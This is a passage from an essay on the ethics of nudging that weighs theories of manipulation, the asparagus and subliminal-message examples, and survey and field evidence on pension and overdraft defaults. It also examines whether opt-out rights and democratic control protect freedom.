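Oliver (2025), in *Clarifying by declassifying*, goes further and proposes dropping the label. He thinks "nudge" originally stood for a coherent, if limited, approach, but that its advocates stretched the term until it lost most of its meaning. Other researchers responded to the limits of nudging with more labels, including "boost", for interventions that build people's competence, and "shove", for coercive ones. Oliver added "budge" in 2013, for regulation that uses behavioural findings to restrain harmful businesses, and he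 would now drop that too. He wants people to judge each intervention on its own terms and ask whether it fits the kind of society they want to live in.

Tor agrees with this diagnosis. He writes that the original definition has been "more honored in the breach than the observance", including by Thaler and Sunstein. Their inclusion of disulfiram and cash-like rewards in a list of nudges supports his claim. But Tor doubts that the word will lose its popularity soon, and argues that researchers need clear definitions to use it coherently.

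Oliver is right that calling a policy a nudge shouldn't decide whether it is acceptable. A town council considering automatic enrolment in a green electricity tariff can ask how much the tariff costs, who would struggle to leave it and whether residents will know they are in it, all without calling the scheme a nudge. The council will also want to know how similar schemes turned out elsewhere, and to find them it needs some way of grouping policies. "Default" may be a better search term than "nudge", but much of the research has "nudge" in the title, so the council would have to check which definition each study used.

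## Whether a cheap and avoidable influence can manipulate

Even if every study used the 2008 definition, the council could not tell from it whether a scheme manipulates residents. The five clauses limit what a nudger may do to people's options, their incentives and the effort of choosing differently, but not how the influence may work on their minds. An influence could therefore meet all five and still manipulate someone. Flattery, for example, can manipulate people without removing an option, changing their incentives or adding to the effort of choosing differently.

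### Asparagus, toothbrushes and LSD

*Asparagus, a Love Story* describes two experiments with 231 subjects, in which researchers suggested to some of them that they had loved asparagus as children. These subjects were more confident than a control group that they had enjoyed asparagus from the first taste. Those who formed this false belief also liked asparagus more, were more eager to eat it in a restaurant and would pay more for it in a shop.

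Suppose a health department planted false memories of liking asparagus in the public, as researchers did in the asparagus study. Shoppers could still buy carrots from the next shelf at the usual price. Saghai lists the study among the cases that Thaler and Sunstein's book or its official blog labelled as nudges. One could object that a planted memory is not a way of presenting vegetables, so it fails clause 1, but the department could meet this objection by putting the suggestion on a sign above the asparagus. Saghai instead excludes the case because the researchers deceive people about their own tastes, so people can't easily resist, which makes the influence a behavioural prod.

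Hausman and Welch imagine a government that makes television stations flash the words "Brush your teeth!" too briefly for viewers to notice, and they assume for the sake of argument that the messages work. In a passage quoted in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018), they suggest that such messages may threaten liberty, broadly conceived, more than punishing drivers who don't wear seat belts. A driver who buckles up to avoid a fine has at least chosen to do so, though from a limited set of options.

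Like the subliminal Coke images, the toothbrush message seems to satisfy clause 5, because a viewer can easily go to bed without brushing. She may be unable to avoid the message itself, but if clause 5 required that she could, Carolyn's cafeteria would fail too, since diners have to look at the food to choose any. Thaler and Sunstein therefore need clause 5 to require only that people can avoid the action, and the toothbrush message meets that requirement.

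Hausman's example of slipping LSD into someone's drink fails clause 1 for the same reason as his valium example. Even Sunstein's looser formula might exclude it, if a person on LSD is no longer free to go her own way. The asparagus sign and the toothbrush message are better counterexamples, because they leave people sober and able to do otherwise.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Most people would probably call all three cases manipulative, but philosophers disagree about why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, medical ethicists widely agree that manipulation undermines consent, but agree much less about how to recognise it, especially in nudges. Cohen (2025) writes in *An Elusive Concept* that there is still no broad philosophical theory of manipulation.

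Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Subliminal advertising is clearly manipulative by this definition, and a road sign warning of deer clearly isn't. Framing a problem to provoke a particular response is a milder form of manipulation. He leaves "sufficiently" vague on purpose, because people make countless choices with little reflection, and if full deliberation were required, nearly every shop window would be manipulative. He suggests that a rough sign of manipulation is that the person often feels justifiably betrayed afterwards.

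His later definitions put more emphasis on respect. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) defines manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he also calls it a form of trickery. As an example, he tells the interviewer that he worked on his book for 15 years, has two children and two dogs, and doesn't know how he will cope if people dislike it.

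The change of wording affects whether defaults count as manipulative. A worker who stays in a pension plan without thinking about it has not deliberated, so the default looks at least mildly manipulative under the 2015 definition. Under the 2025 definition, a default with a clear exit may be respectful enough, because the worker can deliberate whenever she likes. Sunstein concludes in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 2* (2025) that most nudges are not manipulative but "some of them cross the line".

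The philosopher Robert Noggle compares two other approaches in *Manipulation, salience, and nudges* (2018). One treats manipulation as a kind of pressure, and on that view making a fact more noticeable doesn't seem manipulative. Noggle prefers the other, which treats manipulation as trickery. *Interpersonal Manipulation* explains that on the trickery account, a manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator takes to be the norms for belief, desire or emotion. For example, he might try to make her afraid of something he thinks is harmless.

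Noggle concludes that a nudge manipulates if it makes a fact stand out more than its importance to the decision warrants. A restaurant that prints "nuts" in red highlights something true and important. A hotel website that flashes "last room with a green carpet!" may be accurate, but it exaggerates how much the carpet matters.

Hausman and Welch are less concerned with defining manipulation than with the autonomy it takes away. They define autonomy as the extent to which people "have control over their own evaluations and deliberation". An employer who sets up a voluntary pension plan gives her staff a new option. If she also makes enrolment the default to raise contributions, she pushes them towards one choice by means other than rational persuasion. They have practically the same freedom as before but less autonomy, because their choices now partly reflect her tactics.

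The first two accounts have trouble with different cases. A shopper with a false memory of asparagus may deliberate at length about what to buy, so it is not obvious that anyone has failed to engage her deliberation. The trickery account explains this case better, because the researchers gave her a belief they knew to be false. It has more trouble with the toothbrush message, because the government thinks people ought to want clean teeth and so, by its own standards, has given viewers a desire they should have. Noggle could reply that people should acquire desires for reasons, and that a flash on a screen doesn't give them a reason. On Hausman and Welch's account, both cases are objectionable because someone else has taken over part of the person's evaluation.

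### The argument that nudges manipulate

Critics of nudging often rely on an argument like this:

1. Nudges work through non-deliberative processes.
2. To influence people through such processes is to manipulate them.
3. Manipulation is wrong unless something justifies it.
4. So nudging is wrong unless something justifies it.

The conclusion is fairly modest, since it requires only that a nudger have a good enough justification. But Thaler and Sunstein would still not welcome it, because they present nudges as the kind of influence people should worry about least.

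#### Do nudges bypass deliberation?

Some nudges clearly do not manipulate. Sunstein points out that reminding a patient of an appointment doesn't manipulate her, though this does not show that cafeteria displays don't. Saghai says that nudges rely on "shallow" processes, which are quick, take little effort and stop short of full deliberation. The cafeteria display involves no deliberation, whereas the Montana drinking campaign leads students to deliberate, but only along one line of reasoning.

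The philosopher Neil Levy goes further and argues that nudges address people's capacity to reason. According to Parmer, Levy thinks nudges work by "making considerations salient to us" and by disposing us to give them the weight they deserve. For example, a worker who keeps a pension default because she assumes that somebody knowledgeable chose it is responding to a reason, even though she decides quickly.

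Parmer is sympathetic to Levy's view but raises the case of a tobacco advertisement full of attractive smokers. The advertisement makes their good looks salient, though these are no reason to smoke. Levy answers that the mechanism misfires in such cases. Parmer replies that we can't tell a misfire from normal operation if we know only that the mechanism is fast and effortless. Fruit placed at eye level is also a difficult case for Levy, because the height of a shelf is no reason to eat what is on it. Seeing the fruit may, however, remind a diner of a reason she already had.

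#### Is automatic influence always manipulative?

Hansen and his colleague Andreas Maaløe Jespersen reject the second premise. In *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* (2013), they sort nudges by two questions. One is whether the nudge engages people's reflective thinking or changes their behaviour automatically. The other is whether the people nudged could reasonably be expected to recognise its purpose and how it works. The grid looks like this, with one example in each cell:

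| | Transparent | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Engages reflection | A text message about an appointment | A decoy laptop that makes another model look better |
| Works automatically | An office printer set to print on both sides | Fruit at eye level |

Hansen and Jespersen think the serious charge of manipulation applies only to hidden nudges. An employee who sees two-sided pages come out of the printer can guess why somebody chose that setting, and can change it. The setting works through her inertia, but nobody has deceived her. Valerie Joly Chock argues against the objection that automatic nudges are no different from standard cases of manipulation.

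It is debatable whether the placing of the fruit is transparent. Sunstein calls a healthy cafeteria layout "entirely transparent" because everyone can see where the fruit is, but he admits that diners may not know why it is there. Hansen and Jespersen's test for transparency includes the purpose of a nudge, so a visible display can still count as hidden if its purpose is unclear.

The grid is less convincing if it is taken to show that open influence is never manipulative. One of Sunstein's test cases is a father who urges his grown child to visit by mentioning the years he spent raising the child and how little time he himself may have left. The father hides nothing, yet it would be natural to call his appeal manipulative. Klenk, in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation is sometimes overt and is defined by carelessness. On this view, roughly, manipulators care whether their influence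 works but not whether it helps other people see what reasons they have. Someone who sets a printer default might be careless in this sense even if a notice on the lid discloses it.

Hausman and Welch's account supports the second premise more strongly, because it treats any push other than rational persuasion as a loss of autonomy. They soften this in three ways. First, if people's foibles would have influenced them anyway, a nudge arguably leaves the choice no less their own. Second, a cooling-off period counteracts a foible without favouring either option. Third, it matters whether a nudge makes people's decisions more distorted than they would otherwise have been. The toothbrush message does so, but Carolyn's display may not. Hausman and Welch still distinguish deliberate influence from accidental influence, because calculated shaping "imposes the will of one agent on another".

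One reply to critics of nudges is that they expect too much of autonomy. Naked Capitalism's *A Note on the Ethics of Nudges* (2016) argues that people can be autonomous without being hyper-rational. The philosophers Bart Engelen and Thomas Nys use "autonomy" only for setting one's own ends, and call managing to achieve them "autocracy". For example, a worker may decide to save for old age but never get round to it. A default that enrols her in a savings plan helps her achieve an end she set herself.

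This is a good defence of nudges that help people do what they already want. It is weaker when applied to the many workers who have no settled view about pensions, because a default may influence which goal they adopt. Engelen and Nys also argue that realistic autonomy exists within limits that other people and circumstances help to set. That seems right, but it leaves open when a nudger has gone too far.

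#### Is manipulation always wrong?

Some philosophers treat wrongness as part of the meaning of "manipulative", as it is part of the meaning of "cruel". The third premise is then true by definition. But the second premise becomes harder to prove, because a critic has to show that a nudge is wrong before calling it manipulative.

In *Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein prefers to define manipulation before judging whether it is wrong. He thinks a doctor might rightly manipulate a patient to reduce a serious risk to her health. Still, he regards manipulation as presumptively wrong, and in *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) he gives two kinds of reason. The Kantian reason is that manipulation insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The welfare reason is that it overrides people's choices about their own lives, when they usually know best what is good for them.

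These reasons do not always apply together. Suppose a smoker desperately wants to quit, and a misleading advertisement frightens her into quitting. She is better off, so the welfare argument gives little ground for complaint, as Sunstein accepts in his 2015 paper. He says that, on welfare grounds, the norm against manipulation is a rule of thumb that can fail when the manipulator is well informed and well meaning. The Kantian objection still applies, because the advertiser treated her as someone to be manipulated.

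The argument seriously challenges influences that work automatically and whose purpose is hidden, including some versions of the cafeteria display. It is too broad as a case against all nudges, because reminders don't fit the first premise and a default that everyone understands may not fit the second.

### The surgeon's choice of words

Parmer opens his paper with a harder case. A surgeon wants to remove a growth from a patient's throat. The operation may fail, and whether or not it does, the patient will need a feeding tube for a long time. She suspects that he will give the tube and the pain of recovery too much weight. She could tell him that four out of five comparable patients are cancer-free for at least five years, or that one in five continue to suffer from the cancer. She has good reason to think the first wording would make him more likely to agree. Whichever wording she uses,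 she will tell him all about the tube.

The favourable wording leaves both options open, costs the patient nothing and doesn't stop him from refusing. Under Sunstein's 2015 account, it is probably mildly manipulative at most. The patient has the relevant facts and plenty to deliberate about, but the surgeon chose the words for an effect that doesn't depend on his deliberation. Sunstein leaves open whether she has engaged his judgment "sufficiently".

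On Noggle's account, much depends on how the wording changes the weight of each fact in the patient's mind. Suppose the chance of a cure ought to count for 10 in his decision and the ordeal of recovery for 8:

| | Weight of the cure | Weight of recovery | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weights | 10 | 8 | Agree |
| The patient's own weights | 10 | 12 | Refuse |
| After "four in five" | 13 | 12 | Agree |
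| After meeting former patients | 10 | 8 | Agree |

With the favourable wording, he reaches the right decision by making a second mistake that cancels the first. If the surgeon intends this, she is tricking him, even though she is steering him towards the right choice. She could have corrected his first mistake by introducing him to people who had coped with the tube. But if he had instead been underrating the cure, the same wording might have corrected that mistake, and Noggle would have no objection.

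Hausman and Welch object to using people's foibles to get them to make a choice that "they do not judge to be best". The surgeon thinks the patient is wrong about the tube, but instead of arguing with him, she picks words that may get around his objection. She might reply that any wording will influence him. *Nudging, Bullshitting, and the Meta-Nudge* argues that nudging does not necessarily make a patient's consent invalid, and that this is obvious where nudging is unavoidable. But this surgeon can avoid relying on one frame by saying that four in five patients are cancer-free and one in five are not.

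Yeo, in *Framing effects from misleading implicatures*, cites evidence that the two sentences may not give the same information, although the debate usually assumes they do. People can hear "four in five survive" as "at least four in five survive", and "one in five die" as "at least one in five die". Heard this way, the first sentence suggests a survival rate of at least 80 percent, and the second suggests a rate of at most 80 percent. A patient who prefers the operation after hearing the first sentence may then be reasoning well from what he took the surgeon to mean.

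If Yeo is right, the surgeon's wording may be misleading the patient about the numbers, and it does not exploit an irrational response to equivalent descriptions. Misleading him would make the wording worse on the trickery account, at least if the surgeon knows how he will hear it. An easy remedy might be for her to say "exactly four in five", or "about four in five, and it could be a little more or less".

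### Using people's good reasoning against them

Yeo's patient reasons well and is still misled. Parmer makes a similar but more general point. His view that many rules of thumb are good ones helps to defend nudging, but he adds that a nudger can count on people's good reasoning and use it for his own ends.

Suppose a new employee knows little about investing and sensibly follows a rule of keeping the default. Her employer knows that staff reason like this, so he makes the default a fund that pays him a commission and gives them poor returns. She can switch with one click. She makes no error in applying her rule, and the employer's plan works only because she applies it.

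Parmer calls this exploiting one aspect of autonomy to undermine autonomy in other respects. The exploited aspect is self-guidance, which includes reasoning well. The employee guides herself, but towards a goal that the employer has chosen for his own benefit.

A defender of the trickery account could answer that the employer has tricked her, since he relies on her false belief that the default is a sensible recommendation. That seems plausible when the fund is bad. It is less clear when the fund is as good for her as any other and the employer merely gains from it, because her belief is then true. She might still object to his using her trust to make money, but that would be a smaller complaint.

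Parmer's argument limits Levy's defence, because a nudge can manipulate people even if Levy is right that nudges engage their reasoning. The surgeon's case changes in the same way if she is paid for each operation and recommends this one for the fee. Her words and the patient's reasoning could be the same as in the original case. The definition's five clauses would not distinguish the two cases, because none of them mentions motive.

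### What people think of nudges

The objection would be less pressing if the people being nudged didn't mind. In *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, Arad and Rubinstein (2018) asked students at six universities in Germany, Israel and the United States about hypothetical policies. One study described a savings account that paid attractive interest but locked the money away for ten years. Employees had to choose each month how much to put in, up to 8 percent of their salary. Some students could choose to join a scheme that deducted 8 percent automatically. Others read that the government had required employers to enrol everyone in the scheme, and could opt out with a single instruction.

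In another study, the government would require workplace cafeterias either to put green labels on healthy food or to play background music that unconsciously led people to avoid unhealthy food.

| | Germany | Israel | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt negatively about automatic enrolment by the government | 53% | 28% | 42% |
| Would join the savings arrangement by choice | 74% | 79% | 78% |
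| Would stay in it if the government enrolled them | 42–55% | 68–70% | 60–65% |
| Felt negatively about the music | 35% | 45% | 31% |
| Felt negatively about the green labels | 6% | 0% | 4% |
| Preferred labels to music even if labels worked less well | 61% | 67% | 55% |

Most students accepted the music, and most outside Germany accepted automatic enrolment. But more than half in each country would have preferred labels to music even if the labels were somewhat less effective. Both policies aimed to get people to eat less unhealthy food, and almost nobody objected to that goal, so this preference must be mainly about the method.

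Some students also seem to have rejected the savings arrangement because the government was behind it, which Arad and Rubinstein suggest was reactance. In real pension plans, by contrast, automatic enrolment usually raises participation substantially. One likely reason is that opting out of a hypothetical plan takes no paperwork, so inertia has little effect.

To find out why students disliked the music, the researchers asked them whether they agreed with several criticisms of it. The criticism about manipulation was that governments should not influence citizens' personal decisions without their knowledge. Agreement with this statement was the strongest predictor of a negative attitude in Germany and Israel. In the United States, worries about personal responsibility and about where such policies might lead were more important. The statement is about secret influence, though, so it would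 miss people who think that open influence can manipulate too.

Israeli and American students objected less to the cafeteria music when employers introduced it than when the government did. German students objected about as much either way.

Arad and Rubinstein also summarise earlier surveys. Hagman and colleagues found in 2015 that people in Sweden and the United States generally accepted nudges, but most also considered them intrusive. In a representative American sample, Sunstein found majority support for a set of popular nudges, and somewhat less opposition than Arad and Rubinstein found among their students. Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers found that Americans' support depended largely on which party had proposed a nudge and whether its goal was liberal or conservative.

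Opinion is more divided about planting false memories. *Public attitudes on the ethics of deceptively planting false memories* describes two studies in which British and American participants read about a fictional therapy that planted false memories to encourage healthy behaviour. Their reactions ranged from "abject horror" to full support.

### Why approval does not settle the question

People can approve of a policy and still think it manipulates. Among the students who did not oppose the cafeteria music, 43 percent in Germany, 50 percent in Israel and 58 percent in the United States still had concerns about manipulation. They may have thought that better diets justified it. If so, they disagree with the critics about whether the manipulation is justified, but may agree that it is manipulation.

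The American results on party politics raise a further doubt. If people support a default when their own party proposes it but oppose it when the other party does, their answers are weak evidence of whether defaults bypass anyone's judgment.

A majority also can't consent on behalf of everyone else. Sunstein thinks a manipulative nudge is more ethically objectionable when people have not consented to it. If 58 percent of a workforce welcome automatic enrolment in a pension, their approval may be a good reason to adopt it, but it isn't consent from the other 42 percent. Even if those employees opt out of the pension, their employer has still tried to influence them.

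Asking people after the nudge whether they are glad of the result would fit Thaler and Sunstein's aim of making people better off "as judged by themselves", but this can fail if, as Hausman thinks, the default influences the preferences that many employees form. Employees it enrols may come to prefer saving, while those it leaves out may come to prefer having the money now, and either group could later sincerely say that it was better off.

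The asparagus experiments are an extreme example of the same problem. A person with a false memory of loving asparagus may buy it, enjoy it and say she is happy with her choice. Her satisfaction can't show that the researchers treated her properly, because they produced it by deceiving her. A better test would be to tell her what they had done and then ask whether she minded.

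## Whether choice can be restricted while every option stays open

Besides worrying that nudges manipulate people's minds, critics complain that a nudge can leave people with less choice than they seem to have. For example, an employer may give every worker a form for leaving the pension plan, yet hardly anyone uses it.

Arguments about such cases often run three claims together:

- The option is formally open. Nobody has forbidden it, and there is some procedure for taking it.
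- A particular person could take it. She knows about it or could find out, and she has the time, money and skills to complete the procedure.
- People do take it.

An option can be formally open to people who can't use it, and people who can use it may choose not to. A public library lends its Latin books to anyone with a card, but most cardholders can't read them, and most of those who can don't borrow them. Clause 3 of the 2008 definition requires options to be formally open, and clause 5 seems to require that people be able to use them. No clause requires that people actually use them, since a nudge that everyone refused would be pointless. Defenders of nudges tend to infer that people could take an option because it is formally open, while critics infer that they couldn't because so few do.

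### The efficacy dilemma

Wertheimer put the critics' suspicion to Saghai as a question: "Can an influence be both easily resistible and yet rarely resisted?" A nudge that people often resist clearly doesn't control them, but it doesn't achieve much either. If nearly everyone goes along with it, it is hard to see how each of them could easily have refused.

Sometimes people could easily refuse something but almost never do. Few hotel guests turn down a free upgrade, though they would only have to say no. Wertheimer mentions offers that are too good to refuse, and asks what is wrong with them if people are happy to receive them. He thinks whether an influence is compatible with freedom depends on how it works, not on how strong it is.

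Saghai treats "nudge" as a probabilistic term, meaning that a nudge makes it more likely that some people in a group will act in a certain way. That likelihood can rise a lot while each of them remains able to do otherwise, so a group result doesn't show what any individual was able to do.

The comparison with the upgrade is limited, because an upgrade gives the guest a reason to accept it, whereas a default adds nothing to the plan itself. Suppose 45 of 100 workers join a pension plan when they have to sign up, and 90 are in it when the firm enrols them. The first 45 wanted the plan, and the 10 who left were able to leave. The dilemma is about the other 45, who would have stayed out of the same plan if the firm had not enrolled them.

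The opt-out rate can't show why they stay, but experiments could. The table gives the response one would expect for each possible reason.

| Why she stays | If someone pays her $20 to leave | If the firm simplifies the form |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't care either way | Leaves | Stays |
| She trusts the firm's choice | Stays | Stays |
| She wants to leave but keeps putting it off | May leave | May leave |
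| She wants to leave but can't cope with the form | Stays | Leaves |

A small payment should influence only the indifferent worker, and a simpler form only the one who can't cope. Knowing what people wanted beforehand would also help, as it would in the experiments on disclosure.

Some evidence suggests that people who choose the product favored by a decoy, an inferior product that makes another look better, could have chosen otherwise. Congiu and Moscati report that the decoy's effect disappears or shrinks considerably among people with a strong preference for one of the original options. It also disappears when people get enough time and a reason to revise their choice. Pensions are a harder case, because extra time may not help someone who has no settled view about how to invest.

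### Staying in a pension plan and leaving it

Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied an American company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its 401(k) pension plan. This more than doubled participation among new hires, according to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*. Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) quotes Madrian and Shea's finding that the vast majority of participants kept the default contribution rate and investment, although only a tiny fraction of those who had signed up on their own had chosen that combination.

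So many new employees kept the company's default that it is unlikely they all wanted exactly that, but the study doesn't show that they were unable to change it. The published version, *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), attributes their behaviour partly to inertia and partly to a belief that the default was investment advice. An employee who follows advice has not lost an option, even if the advice is bad. The default did hurt many employees, who missed money that their employer would have added if they had contributed more. Simulations in an earlier draft suggested that after a few years the default might even leave total savings lower than a plan that made people decide for themselves.

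Workers can also leave the opposite default, which is not saving. A graph from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) shows plan participation among workers hired before their employer introduced automatic enrolment. About 25 percent were in the plan after one month, 55 percent after two months and 80 percent by the twentieth month. So most workers enrolled themselves, though some took more than a year.

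Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, examined how much of the effect of automatic saving lasts. At nine American firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both, they compared about 62,000 people hired in the year after the change with about 56,000 hired in the year before. They assumed that people would behave the same way in later jobs. On this basis, automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by 0.6 percent of income, and automatic increases raise it by 0.2 percent.

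Across all nine firms, the policies added an average of 0.6 percent of income, or $240 a year for someone earning $40,000. Estimates that counted only the first year's contributions and assumed 85 percent of workers would accept the increases came to 2.6 percent, or $1,040.

Only part of this difference is due to people leaving the default. Workers who weren't automatically enrolled partly caught up, much as Choukhmane found. Many workers also changed jobs before they were entitled to keep all of their employer's contributions.

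The figures on automatic increases are the most relevant to whether people can leave. In a larger group of 21 plans, workers had their contributions raised each year unless they declined:

| Date of increase | Share who accepted it |
|---|---|
| First | 43% |
| Second | 36% |
| Third | 29% |

Most workers, then, declined the first increase. Acceptance is higher in plans run by the investment company Vanguard, at around 60 percent. Choi and colleagues suggest that the dates of the increases may have been more noticeable to workers in their sample. They also mention a state-run scheme in Oregon in which only 47 percent of previously passive savers accepted their first increase. Those savers' earlier passivity evidently did not mean they were unable to opt out.

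Withdrawals are weaker evidence that workers could choose freely. Workers who left a job took out 42 percent of their 401(k) savings, but those under 59½ usually paid a 10 percent penalty as well as income tax. If the account held less than $1,000, the employer could also close it without the worker's consent and send her a cheque, so some people stopped saving for retirement without choosing to.

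Britain seems to show the opposite pattern. Its minimum default contribution rose from 2 to 5 to 8 percent of income, and opt-outs did not increase significantly. The default might have kept workers from leaving, but they also had a better reason to stay, because leaving now meant giving up an employer contribution worth 3 percent of their income, compared with 1 percent at the start.

### A default that banks talked people out of

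Pension defaults generally suit employers and the companies that run the plans, but Willis (2013), in *When Nudges Fail*, examines a default that banks had good reason to fight. In 2010, American regulators barred banks from charging overdraft fees on cash machine withdrawals and one-off debit card payments unless the customer had agreed to overdraft coverage. If the customer did nothing, the bank would decline the transaction without charging a fee.

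The regulators explicitly relied on research about automatic pension enrolment. They particularly wanted to protect people who repeatedly overdrew their accounts. At the banks in one official study, 14 percent of customers paid over 90 percent of all overdraft fees in 2006, and these customers were disproportionately poor or from minorities.

They turned out to be the most likely to leave the default. One large bank reported these figures within months of the change:

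| Overdrafts in a year | Share who agreed to coverage |
|---|---|
| Ten or more | 53% |
| Four to nine | 41% |
| Fewer than four | 21% |

Community banks that offered coverage reported that 60 percent of all their accounts had it.

Banks made leaving the default as easy as possible. They sent stamped cards with a box to tick, put the offer on cash machine screens and telephoned customers who often overdrew. Some customers could not reach their accounts online until they clicked yes or no. The offers continued after customers refused but stopped once they accepted, and in one survey almost half of those who had accepted said they did so at least partly to end the marketing.

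Many customers also misunderstood what they were agreeing to. Nearly two-thirds of those who had accepted said one reason was to avoid bouncing paper checks, which the new rule did not affect. Sixty percent wanted to avoid a fee for declined card payments, though no such fee existed. In a 2012 survey, over half of the people who had paid one of these overdraft fees in the past year did not believe they had agreed to coverage. More than three-quarters of people who had overdrawn said they would rather have a card payment declined than pay $35.

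Even when many people leave a default, they may not be choosing freely. A bank customer who leaves the default by ticking a box to protect her checks has not really decided between a declined card and a $35 fee. A high exit rate is therefore as hard to interpret as a low one. Thaler and Sunstein's ideal of one-click exit also overlooks that easy exit makes it easier for a salesman to get people to leave the default.

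The default may still have done some good. *Making Consumer Finance Work* (Sarin, 2019) used a decade of data from every American bank and zip code and found that the overdraft reform increased consumer welfare, contrary to earlier work by prominent legal scholars. Either way, Willis's evidence counts against this use of a default and not against the definition, since the overdraft default met clause 5 about as fully as a default can.

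### Exits that are cheap on average

Barton and Grüne-Yanoff point out that preferences differ so much in any large population that practically every nudge steers some people against their own preferences. It therefore matters whether those people can opt out.

*Saved by Design* (2022) cites several studies in which employees were slow to change their initial contribution rates, especially if they were young or had low incomes. This might mean only that the rates suited them. Willis notes that automatic enrolment has raised participation most among lower-income workers. Researchers have taken this as a sign that defaults help those who need it most, but she doubts that conclusion because joining is not the best choice for all of these workers. For example, a worker who owes money on a credit card at 20 percent interest might do better to pay that off first, unless her employer adds a lot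 to her pension.

An average can hide how hard it is for some people to opt out. Suppose 90 workers can each leave a plan in five minutes, but another 10 need five hours, more than half a working day, because they have no computer or struggle to read the form. The average is only 34.5 minutes, and the typical worker needs only five.

This plan would probably pass Saghai's test, which is based on the average member of a group. But he counts poverty among the sources of stress that weaken resistance. He also warns that a policy designed to nudge one part of a population may have a stronger effect on another, more vulnerable part, and he holds health officials responsible for such effects if they are reasonably predictable.

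That is a sensible view of their responsibilities, but it doesn't fit well with a test based on the average person. For the ten workers, the plan is what Saghai would call a behavioural prod. It would be clearer to apply clause 5 to each person and say that the plan is a nudge for 90 of the 100. The critics have found a gap in the definition, which does not say for whom avoidance must be easy or how many exceptions are acceptable.

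The gap may also affect how people feel about nudges. Schubert reports that in the survey by Hagman and colleagues, people who liked analytical thinking were less likely to find nudges intrusive. They may have been more confident that they could avoid nudges. Schubert takes the result as a sign that nudging affects some groups more than others, a political question that he thinks most critics have neglected.

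### Open in name only

Rebonato (2014), in *A Critical Assessment of Libertarian Paternalism*, distinguishes the effective ability to reverse a nudge from the nominal ability. He argues that this distinction matters more than how easy reversal is in theory, especially if framing, anchoring and status quo bias are as powerful as libertarian paternalists believe.

One objection is that leaving a default takes initiative, which the case for nudging assumes people lack. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff raise a similar question about Saghai's account, asking whether people who reason imperfectly are also less able to resist a nudge. Congiu and Moscati hold that nudges are easy to avoid when they are transparent and tend to make people deliberate, and they conclude that nudges often lack these features.

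A defender can reply that people will leave once they have enough to lose by staying. The figures on automatic increases fit this reply, since many workers refused the increases once more of their pay was at stake. The employees Madrian and Shea studied fit it less well, because many of them kept their contribution rate even though it lost them money from their employer.

Thaler and Sunstein also treat the freedom to opt out as a safety valve against selfish or mistaken officials, as Schubert explains. It can work only if people leave bad defaults more readily than good ones. In Madrian and Shea's company, many people stayed with a poor default, and in the overdraft case, many left a default that they said they preferred. People could opt out in both cases, but whether they did so was not a reliable sign of whether the default was good.

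Rebonato's objection applies to the definition if "easy" in clause 5 means that the procedure for opting out is simple, because a simple procedure guarantees a procrastinator very little. If "easy" means easy for the person who has to opt out, Rebonato and the definition have much the same standard. The dispute is then about how many defaults meet that standard, which nobody can settle by looking at the opt-out form.

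### The power to nudge

Some critics think that nudging can reduce freedom even if everyone could opt out effortlessly. They draw on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy. Republicans in this tradition hold that you are unfree if someone has the power to interfere in your choices and you do not control that power, even if they never use it.

Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, explains the idea with an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit. A man who wants to eat less sugar gives his partner the key to the candy cabinet, and she agrees to return it at 24 hours' notice. She stops him from eating candy but doesn't make him unfree, because he controls the arrangement. If she had taken the key without asking and could keep it as long as she liked, he would be subject to her will, even if she left the cabinet unlocked.

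Grüne-Yanoff applied this idea to nudging in 2012. He argued that a government that adopts such policies increases its arbitrary power over citizens, and that "the mere mandate to enact these policies decreases liberty". On this view, citizens lose some freedom as soon as the government has permission to nudge them, before it has nudged anyone.

Schmidt reconstructs the argument roughly like this:

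1. Permission to nudge gives officials power to influence citizens' lives.
2. Citizens are free under such a power only if they control it, directly or through others who act for them.
3. They can control it only if they can find out how officials are using it.
4. Nudges are by nature too hard to detect for that.
5. So the power to nudge makes citizens less free.

Sunstein usually replies that some default is unavoidable and that people can refuse the one they get, and he lists automatic enrolment among "freedom-preserving interventions". But the need for some default doesn't mean that officials have to design one to steer people. The ability to opt out is a fair answer to someone who fears losing an option, but it doesn't reassure a republican, because a citizen may be free to leave every default and still have no say in who sets them. Thaler and Sunstein sometimes prefer to have no default,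 and would ask people who collect a driving licence whether they want to be organ donors, but an official still has to word that question.

Schmidt accepts the republican standard but rejects step 4. Like Bovens, he requires only that a watchful person could spot a nudge and understand its purpose, not that people notice every nudge as it happens. Citizens already live with many rules that are harder to understand than a default on a pension form. Car safety standards, the approval of medicines and European farm subsidies, for example, affect what people can buy and at what price. He concedes that framing and anchoring may be harder to detect, and that they call for more care where oversight is weak.

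Schmidt requires democratic control as well as transparency, because citizens could know all about a nudge and still be unable to stop it. This control includes elections, as well as courts, regulators and campaign groups that can question a policy after it has begun. He thinks nudges suit this kind of control because a single school or hospital can afford to run one, and students or patients there may have their own representatives. Some nudges could even let people choose which default applies to them.

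This is a good answer to the claim that nudging must reduce freedom, but it shows only that governments could nudge acceptably. Schubert is less optimistic about what they will do, arguing that politicians who want to be re-elected have reason to prefer nudges that use people's biases over ones that help people overcome them. These politicians may benefit from keeping the biases in place, because that lets them keep influencing people.

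Democratic control also does less for people who keep losing votes. If 70 of 100 residents support a default and 30 oppose it, the 30 can protest and campaign, but the default may remain for years. They therefore need an easy way to opt out. They also need democratic control, because opting out gives them no influence over the next default.

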